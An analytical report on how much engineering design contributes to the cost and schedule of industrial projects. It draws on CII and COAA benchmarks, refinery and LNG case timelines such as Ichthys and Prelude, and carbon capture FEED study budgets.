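An owner could use cheap engineering hours to define the project better before FID rather than keep the saving. CII has long argued that such planning pays for itself. The evidence goes back to CII's *Analysis of Pre-Project Planning Effort and Success Variables for Capital Facility Projects* (1994). The best-known figures are reductions of up to 20% in cost and, as Sindhu reports from CII, up to 39% in schedule.

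CII's *Pre-Project Planning Handbook* (1995), which draws on an investigation of 62 industrial projects, reports a cost reduction of "as much as 20 percent on average versus poorly planned projects". This wording leaves it unclear whether 20% is a maximum or an average. Because the comparison is with poorly planned projects, an owner whose planning is already ordinary should expect a smaller reduction, and one who already plans well may see none.

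Sindhu tested the idea on 439 US industrial projects from CII's database. He or she measured planning effort by the actual cost of the front end as a percentage of the total budget, and compared it with four results: construction cost against budget, duration against the planned schedule, the cost of changes, and the time those changes added. The thesis groups the projects by contract arrangement, by complexity, and by whether the job was an expansion, a new plant or a renovation, which gives eight overlapping groups and 32 correlations.

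Nine of the 32 correlations were statistically significant, all in the direction that favours planning. Chance alone would produce one or two. The clearest pattern was that changes cost less where owners had spent more on front-end planning, with a correlation of −0.57 for new plants and −0.51 for design-build projects, in which one firm both designs and builds. For construction cost against budget, three groups had significant correlations of about 0.25, so planning effort accounted for only around 6% of the variation in the projects' rankings.

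The schedule results were much weaker. Only one of the eight groups showed a significant link, the projects on which a construction manager guaranteed a maximum price. The correlation there was 0.54, but this was the least common of the three contract arrangements that Sindhu studied. In the other seven groups it ranged from −0.17 to +0.07. Overall, there was hardly any connection between spending on the front end and finishing on time, even though the database comes from the same organisation that advertises a 39% shorter schedule.

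The two findings can be reconciled. Sindhu measured how much owners spent on planning, which may not reflect how good the planning was. Sindhu also measured duration against plan, so if good planning led to a shorter schedule and the project just met it, the benefit would not show up. But the positive results have the same weakness, since a project can look good against a generous budget. Sindhu recommends more front-end planning but concedes that the analysis cannot establish cause and effect.

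*Front End Engineering Design (FEED) for Large Industrial Projects* (Yussef, Gibson and colleagues, 2018), a study from Arizona State University, examined the quality of the FEED package rather than its cost. It covered 33 completed projects worth over $8.8 billion in total, an average of about $270 million each, and rated each package's maturity, meaning how complete its documents were. Projects with high-maturity packages had 20 percentage points less cost growth than those with low-maturity packages, measured from the budget that owners approved at the end of FEED.

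On a $2 billion plant, 20 points is $400 million, as much as the entire engineering bill at the top of CII's range. If mature documents caused the difference, an owner with free engineers would do better to spend their time on a more complete FEED package than to produce the usual package for nothing. (Doing both would be better still.)

Later work by the same group makes the cause harder to identify. In *A novel approach for measuring the accuracy of front end engineering design* (2023), Gibson, El Asmar and colleagues scored what appear to be the same 33 projects on 27 factors covering the leadership, the execution team, the management process and the resources available. They call this score accuracy because it represents how far an owner can trust the documents. The gap in cost growth between high and low scorers was again 20 points. Good teams with enough resources presumably produce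 complete documents, so it is very hard to tell from 33 projects whether the documents or the teams kept the cost down. CII funded the 2023 study, and industry professionals volunteered the data.

CII also found, in *Front End Planning: Break the Rules, Pay the Price*, that projects whose planning teams were more closely aligned on goals did almost 10% better on cost and over 16% better on schedule. Even if drafting were free, the operations manager and the project sponsor could still disagree about what the plant is for.

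The Project Production Institute criticizes this whole approach in *The Limitations of Capital Project Benchmarking*. It argues that such statistics are a limited guide to why projects fail, and that major projects still turn out badly after thirty years of recommended practices. That seems a fair warning about causes, but it doesn't affect the cost shares, which are simply one reported number divided by another.

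### From cost to months

CII provides much less data on how long each phase takes. The system it built for COAA calculates each phase's share of total duration, but COAA's report gives only construction's share of cost. The nearest public figure comes from interviews about plants that inject steam underground to loosen heavy oil. *Benchmarking Characteristics of Steam Assisted Gravity Drainage (SAGD) Projects* reports that procurement and construction account for 75% of such a project's cost and 55% of its duration.

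Everything else, which would include the front end, engineering and start-up, therefore takes 25% of the cost and 45% of the time, or 32 months of a six-year project. This supports the general impression that the early, cheap phases take up much of the schedule. But the 32 months are an upper limit on design's share, because they also include approvals, site studies and commissioning.

COAA has better data on how far construction overlaps with design. On average, design was 74% complete when construction began on the US projects and 60% complete on the Alberta projects. A quarter of the US projects had finished at least 95% of the design by then. If a design takes 20 months and progresses evenly, the engineering lead before construction is about 15 months at the US average and 12 months at the Alberta average. The remaining five to eight months of design overlap with construction. Engineers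 who worked twice as fast could bring the start of construction forward by six or seven months, provided that the permits, the site and the first deliveries were ready too.

If design were faster, an owner might prefer to start construction on the same date with more of the design finished. COAA plotted construction cost growth against the percentage of design complete and found the lowest growth, close to zero, on projects that had reached 80 to 90%. The points are widely scattered, and COAA located the best range by looking at a fitted curve. The average project in both places starts construction before design reaches that range, which suggests that many owners accept some risk of rework to save time.

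## From contract to start-up: the schedule of a refinery or gas plant

The average US project in COAA's data started construction with about a quarter of its design unfinished. Whether that causes trouble depends on which part is unfinished. Crews need the foundation drawings in their first weeks on site but don't need the wiring drawings until much later. To find out how much of the schedule depends on engineers, we have to follow the documents through the design office and see what is needed to complete each one.

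### Inside the design office

*EPC Project* (Baron, 2015) gives a typical engineering schedule for an oil and gas plant, with more than 40 activities over 16 months. Process engineers go first, simulating the process on a computer and calculating the flow, temperature and pressure of each stream. They then draw the piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show every pipe, valve and instrument and how they connect, but not their locations on the site. Up to this point, the work mostly takes engineers' hours.

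In Baron's schedule, the contractor then issues the diagrams three times. The owner reviews the first issue, the second goes to a hazard and operability study, and crews build from the third. The study is a long meeting in which engineers and operators go through the plant section by section and ask what would happen if, say, a valve stuck shut. Software could draw the diagrams faster and might prepare many of the questions, but the owner's people would still have to attend the meeting, argue over the questions and agree on the answers.

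Meanwhile, the engineers write a data sheet for each piece of equipment, stating what it has to do, what it should be made of and which standards apply. The sheets take hours to write, but the order can't be placed until suppliers have bid. *The execution of a Complex Project*, a training course (Baron, 2013), lists short-listing, bid analysis, clarifications and negotiations between the inquiry and the purchase order. Engineers do the technical part of the bid analysis, so faster engineering would save a little time, but a compressor maker may still need weeks to price an offer.

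The order starts a slow exchange of vendor data. The vendor's engineers design the machine for this particular plant. According to Baron's course, their drawings are used by the layout, piping, civil, electrical and instrumentation groups, which make up most of the office. Each group checks them and may send back comments, and the vendor then revises the drawings. If a connection turns out to be on the far side of a pump, the piping designer reroutes the line, the load on the steel changes, and the civil engineer may have to redo a foundation.

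According to Mediation Magazine's *Late Production of Certified Vendor Data (CVD)*, an article based on experience of many such projects, this information often arrives much later than the maker promised. The maker has to certify it and the owner has to approve it before the engineers can finish designing the rest of the plant. Some of the same data goes into applications for air permits, so late delivery can delay the permits too. Makers typically want 20 to 30% of the price in advance to pay for project-specific engineering and raw materials.

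In this case the contractor's designers are largely waiting for other designers. If design labour became nearly free everywhere, not just at the contractor's office, the maker's drawings would also come sooner. Some of the wait would remain, because the maker has to choose motors and seals from its own suppliers and a busy factory may put another customer first. Mediation Magazine recommends writing firm dates for the data into the purchase order, with damages if the maker misses them. If that works, part of the present delay comes from how the maker ranks its orders rather than from the hours the work takes.

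Layout work happens at the same time. Designers fix the position of each unit on a site plan, route the main pipes, and build a 3D model that lets software detect a pipe running through a beam. Baron schedules formal reviews of the model at 30% and 60% completion. Most of the work between reviews is design labour. If vendor data is missing, designers can put in a box of roughly the right size and carry on, but they may have to redo the pipes around it.

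Foundations are hard to schedule because crews build them first, but the civil engineers who design them are among the last to get the information they need. They need soil tests from the site, the weight and vibration of each machine from its maker, and the loads on the pipe supports from the piping designers. Only the piping loads would arrive sooner if the contractor's designers worked faster. Once the engineers have all these inputs, the calculation may take a few days.

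The pipe drawings, one or more for every line, come last and show a workshop where to cut and weld. Designers can extract much of their content from the 3D model. The workshop also needs the pipe, which the contractor starts arranging to buy before the design is finished. In Baron's 2015 schedule, the designers count the piping material three times. They use the first count to ask for prices, the second to place the main order, and the third to buy whatever the second missed. The steel supply can then start earlier, but there will be some surplus and some shortages.

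Baron's 2013 course includes a chart of this piping work on a project that lasts 36 months:

| Step | Months marked | Mainly waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Routing studies | 3 | Design office |
| Counting the material | 1 | Design office |
| Technical and commercial clarifications | 2 | Bidders and buyers |
| Manufacture and shipping | 6 | Pipe suppliers |
| Workshop fabrication and installation | 10 | Welders and site crews |

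Done in sequence, these steps take 22 months, and the design office's work takes up four of those months, or 18%. If design were instant, the steps would still take 18 months. These figures exclude the time needed to draw and review the piping and instrumentation diagrams, which must exist before the first step begins. This is a teaching example, but the proportions seem reasonable, since making and shipping the pipe takes time however quickly the designers work out how much is needed.

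During erection, the crews wait mainly for materials, cranes, weather and each other, but they still need some engineering. When a steel beam doesn't fit, a welder may stand idle until an engineer answers the query, and a quick answer could be worth far more than the hour it takes to write.

### Nine months of engineering, three months of lead

It is impossible to design and build an industrial plant without some overlap between the phases, according to the Construction Industry Institute's *Model Planning and Controlling System for EPC of Industrial Projects* (1987). Design and purchasing nearly always have to overlap, because designers need data from equipment vendors. Overlapping design with construction is more of a choice (Winnipeg's planners avoided it), and it determines how far engineering runs ahead of construction.

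A small process plant that needs 28,000 hours of engineering and 80,000 hours of construction takes nine months to engineer and seven to build with teams of normal size, with a peak of about 100 workers on site. For both to finish on the same day, construction would have to start two months after engineering. That is too soon in practice, because the first crews need approved foundation drawings, concrete, steel and a site they can enter. If the minimum is three months, construction starts at the end of month 3 and finishes at the end of month 10, a month after the last drawings come out.

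Engineering therefore runs for 90% of the project, but only the three months before construction starts, or 30% of the project, add to the schedule. The other six months of design overlap with construction.

In those three months the designers use about 35% of their hours, or 9,800 hours, which is equivalent to about 20 people working full time. If they worked twice as fast, engineering would take four and a half months, less time than construction. The project would still last ten months unless the three-month minimum also came down. Part of that minimum is design labour, and the rest is approvals, vendor data, purchasing and getting crews to the site. Faster design would save between zero and three months, probably nearer the middle than either end.

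This example assumes an owner who is willing to build from a design that is only about a third complete. The averages in COAA's data were 60% in Alberta and 74% in the US. If design progresses evenly, the same plant would look like this:

| Design complete when construction starts | Engineering lead, months | Total, months | Lead as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 35% | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| 60% | 5.4 | 12.4 | 44% |
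| 74% | 6.7 | 13.7 | 49% |
| 100% | 9 | 16 | 56% |

The engineers do the same work in each row, but a cautious owner would gain much more from faster design than one who starts building with a third of the drawings finished.

The lead's share of the schedule also depends on the size of the job. A bigger job gets a bigger team, so its duration grows more slowly than its hours. Suppose that ten times the hours take twice as long, so engineering takes 18 months and construction 14. The lead could then be as short as four months, or 22% of the total, but the engineers would issue the last drawings on the day the crews finished. If the crews need them two months earlier, the lead is six months out of 20, or 30% again. For a much smaller job, with four and a half months of engineering and three and a half of construction, the three-month minimum makes the lead 46% of the total. The share therefore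 falls as small jobs get bigger and then roughly levels off, at least until deliveries of long-lead equipment determine the schedule.

These figures exclude the process design that comes before detailed engineering. If that adds 12% to the 28,000 hours, or 3,360 hours, five or six process engineers would need about four months. That is longer than the three-month lead, though it takes about a third as many hours, because few people can usefully work on it at once. Hardly anything else can start until they finish. Extra staff might not speed this stage up much, but software that did the calculations in a day could, provided the owner had already decided what the plant should make.

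### Contract lengths for refineries and gas plants

Refineries take far longer than ten months. The Duqm refinery in Oman was to process 230,000 barrels of crude oil a day, and three groups of contractors shared $5.75 billion of the work. Nicklin (2018) reports in *EPC work commences at Duqm Refinery* that the contractors received formal notice to proceed in April 2018 and that the owners expected the plant to be ready for start-up 42 months later. The contractors would begin with detailed engineering in their home offices, where the refinery's staff would join them.

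Digital Refining's *Petrofac awarded Duqm refinery project* (2017) gives a figure of 47 months, but only for the refinery's utilities and storage package, worth about $2 billion. That figure includes commissioning, training and start-up operations, and this extra work after construction could easily explain the five-month difference. The two figures also date from different stages. The 47-month schedule was announced in August 2017, when the award still depended on the owners completing their financing, and nearly nine months passed before the notice to proceed. The contractors may have done some early engineering in that time, but faster design would not have sped up the financing.

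Both numbers fall roughly within the usual range. Khurshid, in *Lifecycle of Projects in Refinery*, writes that EPC contracts in refineries often run for two to four years and take up half of a life cycle of 48 to 90 months. The life cycle starts with the feasibility study and ends with a year in which the contractor must repair defects. On a 90-month project, Khurshid's typical percentages give 11 months for feasibility and concept design together, 11 for the FEED package, 12 for tendering, when contractors bid on that package, and 45 for the EPC contract.

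Khurshid does not divide the EPC contract into engineering, procurement and construction, which overlap. The closest figure to a norm for engineering is Baron's 16 months, which would be 38% of a 42-month contract, although a refinery as large as Duqm may well need longer. If construction starts when the design is 35% complete, design work runs for between five and six months beforehand, or 13% of the contract. If construction starts at 74%, that period is almost 12 months, or 28%. It includes time for the owner's reviews and vendor data, so instant design could remove at most this much from the start of such a contract.

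### A Korean simulation of late design

*Onshore Oil and Gas Design Schedule Management Process Through Time-Impact Simulations Analyses* (Yi, Lee and Ahn, 2019) appears to give design a much bigger role, reporting that engineering affects a project's total duration up to ten times as much as procurement or construction. Yi works for Daewoo Engineering & Construction, which supplied the data.

Researchers studied the schedules of three onshore oil and gas projects that a Korean company had carried out abroad. The schedules had 2,100 to 4,400 activities each, with thousands of links showing which activity must finish before another can start. All three projects overlapped design with construction and had very little float, which is the time an activity can run late without delaying the finish date.

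For each activity, the researchers entered an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic duration. A computer then ran the schedule 1,000 times, drawing durations at random from those ranges. Their baseline was the duration within which 85% of the runs finished, which was 55 months for the first project and 42 for each of the others. The real projects took longer, because the simulation left out unforeseen events.

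Next came the delays. In each project, Yi and colleagues picked the two most influential activities from engineering, two from procurement and two from construction, all of them on the critical path or within 30 days of it. They added 2, 10, 30 or 60 days to these activities and recorded how far the finish date moved. Two days made almost no difference anywhere. The other results, in days of delay to the whole project, were as follows:

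| Project | Phase with the delay | 10 days added | 30 days added | 60 days added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineering | 3 | 17.5 | 54.5 |
| 1 | Procurement or construction | 0 | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| 2 | Engineering | Minimal | 2.5 | 28 |
| 2 | Procurement or construction | Minimal | 2.5 | 12 |
| 3 | Engineering | Minimal | 12.5 | 42.5 |
| 3 | Procurement or construction | Minimal | 4.5 | 24 |

The factor of ten comes from a single comparison, 17.5 days against 1.8 in the first project. With 60 days added, engineering had about 7.5 times the effect in that project, 2.3 times in the second and 1.8 times in the third. In the second project, a 30-day delay had the same effect whichever phase it was in. A fairer summary of the 60-day results would be that engineering had about twice the effect in two of the three projects.

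The numbers for procurement and construction are also odd because they are identical in every case, so they share a row here. Yi and colleagues don't explain the match. Delays in making a compressor and in building pipework on site would rarely have exactly the same effect on three different schedules. The second project is especially puzzling because its critical path included the fabrication of the main compressor. Adding 60 days to a task with no float should delay the project by about 60 days, but the procurement delay moved the finish by only 12 days. Perhaps the researchers delayed some other task, or the random durations often made another chain of tasks critical. Either way, the engineering rows look more trustworthy than the comparison with the other phases.

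The float absorbs short delays in engineering. Once it is used up, each further day of delay holds up the project by about a day. In the third project, for example, the first 30 days of late engineering delayed the project by 12.5 days, and the next 30 delayed it by another 30.

A bigger problem is that the simulation measures sensitivity to delay, which people may mistake for how much time design takes or how much time we could save by speeding it up. A one-week task that finishes two months late can delay a project by two months, but doing it instantly would save at most a week.

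Shortening a task can save less time than lengthening it by the same amount would add. Suppose one chain of tasks runs through the piping design and takes 42 months, and another runs through a compressor and takes 41 and a half. Adding two months to the piping design makes the project last 44 months. Taking two months off only reduces it to 41 and a half, because the compressor chain now sets the finish date. These three projects had tight schedules, with many chains of nearly equal length, which made them very sensitive to delay and very hard to shorten.

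The study does support the view that late drawings put these projects' schedules at risk. The largest effect, 54.5 days, is only about 3% of the first project's 55 months, but real engineering can slip by much more than 60 days. A 16-month engineering phase with the 50% average slip that IPA reports would finish eight months late. If cheap design labour prevented most of that delay, it could be valuable even if it did nothing to shorten the original plan.

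Yi and colleagues also tested which design work mattered most. Delays of 30 days or more to piping design had a major effect on all three projects, and delays to process design had a major effect on two. On average, piping tasks made up 28% of the items on the critical path, more than any other type. That percentage partly reflects how planners divide the work, because splitting one task into five adds items without adding time. The researchers explain their results by the large amount of data that designers in different disciplines must exchange, which makes their work more interdependent than procurement or construction. Piping designers depend on the process diagrams, the connections on the equipment makers' products and the structural steel, so delays in any of these tend to delay piping design too.

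Faster design might help most when vendor drawings arrive late. If a pump drawing arrives two months late and contradicts the model, a piping team may need weeks to redo the affected lines. If software could do that overnight, the contractor would recover some of the lost time. The contractor would still have to wait for the drawing, so Yi and colleagues advise contractors to track important vendor documents and tie payments to them.

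### Equipment that takes two years to arrive

On many projects, the sequence of tasks that sets the finish date includes manufacturing a major piece of equipment. A large compressor, for example, needs forgings, machining, assembly and tests, and it has to wait its turn behind other customers' orders. When it reaches the site, crews still have to set it on its foundation, align it, connect its pipes and cables, and test it. Other work on the plant can continue in the meantime, but the plant can't start without the compressor.

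These waits have become longer. Mishra reports, on anecdotal evidence, that equipment which took 18 months to deliver before the pandemic now takes 24. Suppliers are stretched and are not investing in more capacity, so the old delivery times are unlikely to return soon. Procurement was the major risk named for over 75% of the projects costing more than $50 million that IPA examined in 2024, a share that had risen steadily since 2020.

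Suppose a contractor needs two months to specify a compressor, four to collect bids and agree on an order, 18 for delivery, and 12 to install it and get the plant ready to run, for a total of 36 months. If delivery takes 24 months instead, the total rises to 42, and design work elsewhere in the plant can't shorten it. Writing the specification instantly would cut the total to 40 months. That would save about 5%, or a third of the time added by the slower delivery. Faster engineers might also take a few weeks off the bid analysis.

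The main remedy is to order sooner. Mediation Magazine says that owners often have to place such orders well before they hire the EPC contractor, and Mishra finds that more owners are ordering before FID. Ordering early also gets vendor data to the civil and piping designers sooner, so they can start with real weights and connections instead of guesses.

The drawback is that the owner has to put down a deposit for a plant it may never build. On a $40 million machine, a deposit of 20 to 30% is $8 million to $12 million. The owner also can't choose the machine until the process design is nearly settled, so faster engineering can bring start-up forward even when the machine's delivery determines the finish date. If the process engineers settled the compressor's duty two months earlier in FEED, the owner could order it two months earlier, as long as its executives were willing to risk the deposit.

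## LNG export plants: a small engineering bill and a long sequence of stages

A liquefaction plant takes in natural gas, removes the components that would freeze or are worth more sold separately, and cools the rest to −162°C to make liquefied natural gas (LNG), which tankers can carry. Most plants have one or more trains (production lines built around large refrigeration compressors), storage tanks and a jetty. The owners are often listed companies that announce each stage to their investors, so we can give the actual timeline of one plant as well as a cost breakdown.

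### What it costs to engineer an LNG plant

*LNG Plant Cost Reduction 2014–18* (Songhurst, 2018), a paper for the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, divides an LNG plant's capital cost into five categories. The last column of the table applies the paper's percentages to the LNG Canada plant in British Columbia. *Outlook for Competitive LNG Supply* (Steuer, 2019) puts the plant's cost at $14 billion, excluding its gas wells and pipeline.

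| Cost line | What it covers | Share | On a $14 billion plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's costs | Home-office team and specialist consultants overseeing the project | 10% | $1.4 billion |
| Engineering and project management | EPC contractor's staff, mainly in the home office | 8% | $1.1 billion |
| Equipment | Individually numbered items, such as compressors | 30% | $4.2 billion |
| Bulk materials | Piping, instruments, electrical materials | 20% | $2.8 billion |
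| Construction | Site labour, and materials such as concrete | 32% | $4.5 billion |

The 8% for engineering includes project management, yet it is well below the 15 to 20% that CII gives for custom process plants. The size of LNG plants is probably the main reason. According to Songhurst, engineering costs don't rise in proportion to output, because the drawings for the first train can be reused for the second. It isn't clear which line contains the fee for front-end engineering design (FEED), so design's share could be somewhat higher than 8%. It can't be more than 18% unless some design work is included in the price of the equipment.

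These percentages are also old. Songhurst took them from a 2014 paper, and an undated US government page, *LNG Industry Costs Declining*, gives nearly the same split, with about half for construction and related costs, 30% for equipment and 20% for bulk materials. When that page was written, a plant making 8.2 million tons a year cost $1.5 billion to $2 billion, or roughly $180 to $240 per ton of annual capacity. Songhurst's plants mostly cost $600 to $1,400 per tonne. The cost categories probably didn't all rise at the same rate, so the split looks more like a rule of thumb than a measurement.

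Recent work focuses on total costs. Fazeliyanova (2026), in *Rising Marginal Costs in LNG Liquefaction*, finds that liquefying gas at proposed plants will cost about 45 to 55% more per unit than at plants running or under construction. The reasons include more remote sites and higher engineering and construction costs. These could raise or lower engineering's share of the total.

Engineers influence far more of the budget than the part spent on their work. Songhurst reports that large oil companies' in-house standards can add 20 to 50% to the cost of equipment and materials. Some suppliers strip down their standard machines and rebuild them to comply. Equipment and bulk materials make up half of the plant's cost, so if the premium applied to all of them, it would be 8 to 17% of the total. Dropping those standards could therefore save one to two times the whole engineering bill. Free design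 labour wouldn't remove the premium, and might lead owners to add more requirements.

### Waiting for bids

LNG projects traditionally went through a feasibility study, a concept study, FEED and then an EPC contract, and owners held a competition for each stage. Each competition took time because someone had to write the inquiry documents, contractors had to prepare bids, and the owner had to compare them and get the award approved. Songhurst says this made projects take considerably longer, but doesn't say how many months it added. Khurshid's percentages for refineries work out to 12 months for the EPC tender alone on a 90-month project. If the concept and FEED competitions took three months each, the three would total 18 months.

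Most of that is commercial waiting rather than design work, and design may stop until the owner hires the next designer. The competitions can also create extra design work. An EPC contractor that takes over another firm's FEED package may find faults in it, or dislike it simply because someone else produced it. The FEED contractor knows the job best, but that often led it to see more risks than its rivals and bid too high.

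One remedy is to choose a single contractor at the start, mainly on experience, and agree a fixed price once the design is far enough along. This avoids later rounds of bidding, and Songhurst thinks it has worked well with Bechtel. But the owner gives up some bargaining power, and some countries require competitive bids.

Another approach is to pay two or three contractors to do the FEED in parallel and have each one price the EPC contract. Caswell, in *With the Cost of New Plants, Can LNG Remain Competitive?*, describes FEED competitions and EPC bidding as the two usual ways contractors compete for LNG work. The Japanese company INPEX is using a "dual FEED" for the floating production vessel of its Abadi project in Indonesia. PortNews reports that two consortia are designing the vessel separately and that the winner will get the EPC work.

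A dual FEED spends twice the design labour to avoid a later round of bidding. If that labour were nearly free, every serious bidder could prepare a full FEED package, and the owner could go from FEED to EPC with competing prices already in hand. Cheap design would then shorten a wait that doesn't appear on the schedule as design at all. (The contractors would still worry about rivals seeing their best ideas.)

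### Ichthys: ten years from site to first cargo

INPEX also operates Ichthys, which pipes gas 889 km from a field off Western Australia to a two-train plant in Darwin. INPEX's *Location for the Ichthys LNG Facility* (September 2008) announced the choice of site, a major part of selecting the concept. At the time, the company expected FID around the end of 2009 and the first LNG in late 2014 or early 2015.

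INPEX's *Ichthys Project LNG Plant FEED* (2009) announced the FEED award in January 2009. The company's annual report, INPEX (2011), puts the end of the LNG plant's engineering before FID in March 2011. INPEX (2012) confirmed FID on 13 January 2012, and INPEX (2018) reported the first cargo in October 2018. That gives the following calendar:

| Period | Dates | Months | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
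| Site choice to FEED award | Sept 2008 – Jan 2009 | 4 | 3% |
| FEED for the LNG plant | Jan 2009 – March 2011 | 26 | 21% |
| End of that FEED to FID | March 2011 – Jan 2012 | 10 | 8% |
| FID to first cargo | Jan 2012 – Oct 2018 | 81 | 67% |
| Total | Sept 2008 – Oct 2018 | 121 | |

If we count from August 1998, when INPEX acquired the exploration permit, the total doubles to about 242 months and FEED's share falls to 11%.

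INPEX had planned to finish this FEED during 2009, so it took more than twice as long as intended. At least some of the extra time went into design work. Energy News Bulletin's *Inpex to delay Ichthys FID, start-up* reports that the company blamed the complexity of the FEED when it first postponed FID. In May 2010 it postponed FID again, to the end of 2011. Wilkinson (2010), in *Inpex confirms delay at Ichthys LNG project*, reports that INPEX wanted to optimise the design, especially by making the offshore processing platform lighter, and to have more time to prepare and evaluate tenders. Faster engineers could have tried lighter platforms sooner. But INPEX may not have been in a great hurry. Mizuho Securities suggested at the time that the company was reviewing the project's costs while gas demand was growing slowly.

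The environmental permits took even longer than the FEED. The first filings for the Darwin site date from May 2008 (INPEX 2008). The company submitted its draft environmental statement in April 2010, the public commented from July to September, and a supplement answering the comments followed in April 2011. Two governments approved the project, the federal government second, in June 2011. The process took 37 months and ended three months after the LNG plant's FEED.

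Tenders and sales contracts filled much of the remaining time. INPEX's *Ichthys Project releases Invitation to Tender for Onshore Gas Processing Facilities* (2010) reports that the FEED contractor, the JKC joint venture, would invite bids for more than 70 onshore packages in the months after December 2010. By FID, INPEX had binding contracts for all of the plant's LNG for 15 years. It announced one of these, with five Japanese utilities, only at the end of 2011 (INPEX, 2011). Business News' *Inpex tips delay on Ichthys decision* (2011) reports that FID might slip into January because of the Christmas and New Year holidays.

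Some design work continued during the ten months between the LNG plant's FEED and FID, because INPEX had awarded a separate FEED contract for the offshore facilities and the pipeline, and major offshore engineering was still under way in 2011.

If all the FEED work had finished at the end of 2009, as planned, INPEX could have held the tenders in 2010, and the last permit would have arrived in June 2011. If the buyers had been ready by then, FID could have come about seven months earlier, which is 6% of the calendar. The saving would have been larger if missing design data was delaying the environmental statement, and zero if the buyers wouldn't have signed any sooner. Either way, it is much less than the 26 months the FEED took.

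FID came about two years later than first planned. INPEX had planned to start production by the end of 2016, about 60 months after FID, but the first cargo left 22 months late, a slip of 37%. At an investor event transcribed by Logmi Finance (2025), INPEX director Hitoshi Okawa said the contracts didn't make clear which work the fixed price covered and which work the contractor could bill separately. This led to a major dispute, and the project finished 23% over budget. JKC had done the FEED and then won the onshore EPC contract, so keeping the same contractor didn't protect the project from a badly drafted agreement. Okawa also said that INPEX, then unknown in Australia, had great difficulty recruiting staff before FID. Cheap design labour might have helped with that, at least for the design jobs.

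For Abadi, INPEX started FEED in August 2025 and planned to reach FID in 2027. It is working on permits, finance, sales and talks with the Indonesian government at the same time, so finishing FEED early would bring FID forward only if all of those finished early too.

### LNG Canada: permits in hand, but no decision

The owners of LNG Canada had their main permits by May 2016 but did not make the final investment decision (FID) until October 2018, 28 months later. The project received an environmental certificate in June 2015, a plant permit in December 2015 and an export licence in May 2016 (BC Energy Regulator, 2026).

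Steuer points to commercial problems. Each partner had to find its own share of the gas, and the Malaysian company Petronas, which had large reserves nearby, joined only in May 2018. Buyers were also wary of committing to such expensive projects, and the partners eventually went ahead without waiting for new long-term contracts. Engineers may well have been refining the design and the price during those 28 months, but faster design work seems unlikely to have brought in a partner with gas.

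The first cargo left in June 2025, 81 months after FID, the same as at Ichthys. Construction of the plant started in January 2020, so the engineering lead after FID was at most 15 months, or 19% of the 81 months. The true figure is probably lower, because contractors also have to prepare the site and order materials before building. Songhurst mentions that site preparation for the Nigerian LNG projects included loading a swamp with rock for 18 months to get a stable foundation.

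### Prelude and its 1.6 million hours

Shell's Prelude, a floating LNG plant off north-western Australia, is among the least standard designs for such projects. Milne (2017) explains in *The Prelude floating LNG design challenge* that the designers had to shrink a complex plant to fit on a vessel and make it safe in cyclones. Songhurst reports that Shell put 20 years of development and more than 1.6 million hours of engineering into the design, which it hoped to reuse on later vessels.

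JPT's *Prelude FLNG Takes Seas* gives a cost of $12.5 billion. At $100 an hour, 1.6 million hours would cost $160 million, which is only 1.3% of that. But MarineLink says that these were the hours for FEED, so the detailed engineering would come on top. If FEED was 15 to 25% of the engineering, as in Poddar's estimate for front-end work, the total would be 6.4 to 10.7 million hours, costing $640 million to $1.07 billion. That is 5 to 9% of the project's cost, about the same share as on an ordinary LNG plant. (A first-of-its-kind vessel may need more of its engineering before FID than Poddar assumes, in which case the total would be lower.)

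So an extremely unusual design did not necessarily mean an unusually large engineering share, probably because the vessel was also expensive to build. Songhurst puts Prelude's cost at $2,000 per tonne of annual capacity, compared with $600 for a simpler floating plant with a standard design.

The 20 years are also a poor guide to how long the design took. According to JPT, more than 600 engineers worked on it. At 2,000 hours a year each, 600 people would work 1.6 million hours in 16 months. They presumably didn't all work on it full time at once, so the FEED would have taken longer, but far less than 20 years. Shell found the Prelude gas field only in 2007 and took FID in 2011, so most of the 20 years must have gone into developing the technology before there was a particular project to design. If the FEED had taken no time, the four years between discovery and FID could have been shorter,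 depending on how much of that time went on drilling, permits and contracts. After FID, Shell spent more than seven years finishing the design, building the vessel and getting it ready, and the vessel still hadn't started up in October 2018.

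## Front-end studies with published budgets and dates: carbon capture plants and copper mines

INPEX announced when FEED for Ichthys began, and Shell disclosed how many hours went into Prelude, but neither published both the cost and the dates of the same study. More is published about studies paid for with public money. The US Department of Energy has funded FEED studies for carbon capture plants since 2019, and recipients must publish a report (Hackett, 2024, *Power FEED Study Review Summary and Comparison to NETL Baseline*). Copper mining companies listed on Canadian stock exchanges must also publish technical reports on their deposits.

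### Less than 1% of the plant's cost

A capture plant passes a power station's exhaust gas through a solvent that absorbs the carbon dioxide. It then heats the solvent with steam to release the carbon dioxide, which compressors push through a pipeline to be buried or used in oil fields. In the government-funded studies, engineers designed such plants for existing power stations.

Three of the carbon capture studies have a known budget, schedule and plant cost. Enchant Energy's *San Juan Generating Station Carbon Capture* (2025) covers a coal-fired power station in New Mexico. *Front End Engineering Design of Linde-BASF Advanced Post-Combustion CO2 Capture Technology* (Lunsford, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2022) covers Plant Daniel, a gas-fired power station in Mississippi, and Southern Company gives the study's budget. Minnkota Power Cooperative's *Front-End Engineering & Design* (2023)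 covers Project Tundra, at a coal-fired power station in North Dakota. The planned length of the San Juan study comes from the milestones in *Large-Scale Commercial Carbon Capture Retrofit of the San Juan Generating Station* (Selch and Mandelstam, 2020).

| Study | FEED budget | Planned months | Actual months | Estimated plant cost | FEED as share of plant cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Juan | $9.4 million | 24.5 | 35.5 | $1.55 billion | 0.6% |
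| Plant Daniel | $7.1 million | 24 | 33 | $752 million | 0.9% |
| Project Tundra | $13.1 million | 15 | 45 | $1.94 billion | 0.7% |

The durations cover the whole government award, so they include paperwork before and after the engineering. The schedule slipped by 45% at San Juan, 38% at Plant Daniel and 200% at Tundra.

Hackett advises against comparing the plants' costs directly because each team made its own assumptions about taxes, inflation and owner's costs. Homsy, Hughes and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning in *Front-end engineering design studies*. The percentages are therefore rough, but all three are far below the 3 to 5% that Merrow gives for the whole front end of a megaproject.

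One reason is that a FEED study is only part of the front end. Enchant had already paid for a pre-feasibility study of San Juan, and Project Tundra's team later asked the state for help with another round of engineering to finish the design and settle the price. The firms that supplied the capture technology had also developed it at their own expense.

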